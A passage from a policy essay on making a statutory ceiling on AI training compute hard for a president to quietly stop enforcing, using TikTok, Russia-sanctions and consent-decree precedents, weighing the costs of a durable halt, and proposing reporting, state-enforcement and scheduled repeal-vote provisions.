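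**Reporting** would reveal whether enforcement had been paused. Anyone with a phone could see that TikTok was still running, but a training run is hard to see from outside. Bondi's letters became public only in July 2025, through a Freedom of Information Act request. A 2002 law requires the attorney general to tell Congress about any policy of not enforcing a statute on the ground that it is unconstitutional, but it arguably does not cover the letters, because Bondi presented her position as a reading of the statute. A halt should require notice of any decision not to enforce it, whatever the reason, and should send developers' reports to the states as well as to the department.

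The law could require **a vote of Congress before the ban is lifted**, but the protection this gives depends on what happens if Congress does nothing. In 2017, worried that Trump would drop sanctions on Russia, Congress gave itself 30 days to review any attempt to lift them and pass a resolution against it. In January 2019 the Treasury prepared to lift sanctions on companies linked to the oligarch Oleg Deripaska. The House voted 362–53 against lifting them, and 57 senators agreed, three short of the 60 needed, so the sanctions ended. Trump could also have vetoed the resolution. If the law had required Congress to approve the change, those votes would have blocked it. An approval requirement would be constitutional, because Congress would be passing a law each time. But it would apply only to formal changes, and a president could still pause enforcement, as Trump did with TikTok.

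**Court orders** are harder for a president to withdraw. TikTok's predecessor, Musical.ly, settled a case over children's data in 2019 through a consent decree, an agreement that a judge enforces. Law360's *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree* reports that a federal judge in California said he would not end the decree just because the Justice Department asked. A developer that broke the ceiling could settle on similar terms, with an independent monitor who reports to the court.

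### The case against a halt that is hard to end

A ban can stay in force after the reasons for it no longer apply. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civilian supersonic flight over land because of the noise. The rule limited speed rather than noise, so it covered even designs that might fly fast without a loud boom. It was still in force when Trump ordered its repeal in 2025. A compute ceiling has the same weakness because it limits computing power rather than danger, and it would probably stop more harmless models the longer it lasted.

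Ending a ban may not restore the work it stopped. In 1981 President Reagan lifted the restrictions on reprocessing nuclear fuel, but the reprocessing plant at Barnwell never opened. After a ten-year halt, the engineers who know how to carry out the largest training runs might have moved to other work or other countries.

A mistaken halt would also be hard to recognize, because nobody would be allowed to train the model that could show the fear was exaggerated. Researchers could study smaller models and the theory of control, but opponents of lifting the halt could always answer that the results might not hold for models above the ceiling. Sick people might also wait longer for treatments that better AI could have found. Supporters can reply with Judge Warren's reasoning in the hydrogen bomb case, that a later decision can correct an unnecessary restriction but not a catastrophe. That argument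 is strong if the risk of catastrophe is substantial, but it weakens as the risk falls, and people disagree enormously about how large the risk is.

Durable rules would also bind a president in a crisis. If China were about to build a dangerous system, or if defending hospitals against AI-driven attacks required a larger model, people could die while the president waited for Congress or a four-fifths vote. Under state enforcement, a state attorney general with a grudge could also sue a developer that the federal government had good reason to leave alone.

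Making a ban hard to repeal could also thwart voters who elect a president and a Congress that promised to end it. The Supreme Court has recognized since *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810) that one legislature cannot limit the general lawmaking power of the next, so a clause requiring a two-thirds vote of Congress for repeal would not bind later Congresses. A ban that is harder to end may also be harder to pass, since critics like Marcus already oppose the Sanders–Casar bill for its permanence.

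These objections are stronger against measures that block repeal than against measures that deter a president from ignoring the law. The outline statute could therefore include a tenth provision that makes it easier to repeal the law openly and harder for a president to quietly leave it unenforced.

- State attorneys general may sue for daily fines and an order stopping a run. Fines remain collectable for 12 years, whatever officials have promised.
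- The attorney general must publish any decision not to enforce the ceiling within seven days.
- An exemption for more than one developer takes effect only if Congress approves it. Licenses for single developers do not need a vote.
- Every two years, each chamber votes on whether to repeal the ceiling, by simple majority and without a filibuster. If the repeal fails, the ceiling stays.

Each chamber controls its own procedure, so a later Senate could cancel the scheduled vote. It would have to do so in public.
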